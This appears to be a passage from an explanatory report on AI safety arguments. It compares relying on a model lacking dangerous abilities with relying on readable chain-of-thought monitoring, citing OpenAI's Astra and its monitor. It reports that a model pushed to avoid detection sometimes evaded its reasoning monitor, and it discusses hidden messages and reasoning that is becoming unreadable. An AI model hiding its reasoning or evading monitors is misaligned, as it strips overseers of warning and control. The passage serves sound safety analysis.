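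When OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, which suggests that the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the tasks models can do with little reasoning are probably getting harder, since their ability to work without written reasoning has grown much faster than researchers expected.

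The cause of the decline isn't certain. According to Forkast, Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, in which information can pass through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Korbak and colleagues warned about this kind of change. But Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Both had signed the 2025 paper.

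OpenAI describes training the model to behave well as its main protection against harmful actions, and monitoring as an additional layer. It also says it needs ways to check models that don't depend on reading their reasoning. This follows the advice of Korbak and colleagues. Yet OpenAI has extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, which takes considerable computing power, and it treats the ability to detect and stop harmful actions as necessary for a Critical model. The monitor checks actions as well as reasoning, so it would still be of some use if the reasoning became useless, but it would give less warning, because a plan appears in the reasoning before the model carries it out.

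### How the two limits differ

| | The model lacks a dangerous ability | The model must reason in readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life | Often one or two model generations | Unknown, with a substantial decline 14 months after the 2025 warning |
| Manner of failure | Abrupt, when a new model passes the tests | Gradual with training, or abrupt with a new design |
| How the developer finds out | Ability tests before release, if they are hard enough | Readability tests, since harmless-looking text gives no warning |
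| Replacement | Refusals, monitoring and restricted access, all in use | Better-behaved models and other ways to check them, still under development |

The inability argument is the safer of the two to use, provided that the developer has the next safeguards ready and drops the argument when it can no longer rule out the ability. When the argument fails, it usually fails for the next model, and the earlier one remains as safe as it was. A downloadable model is an exception if its developer overlooked an ability or somebody adds one through further training.

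If readable reasoning fails as a safeguard, a developer would also have to use another method to retest any model it approved because the model's reasoning looked harmless. It still makes sense to monitor reasoning, because this catches real problems today and doesn't require removing any other protection, but it shouldn't be the main reason for releasing a dangerous model.

The two defences are also connected. When a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do harm, it relies more on monitoring the model's reasoning, but a more capable model may be better at working without readable reasoning. Developers have more control over the second limit, because they can choose to keep a design that has to write its reasoning down, while dangerous skills can arrive as a by-product of general progress, as they did with Mythos Preview. If the alternative is faster or cheaper, keeping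 that design costs money, and a company is unlikely to keep it unless its competitors do the same.
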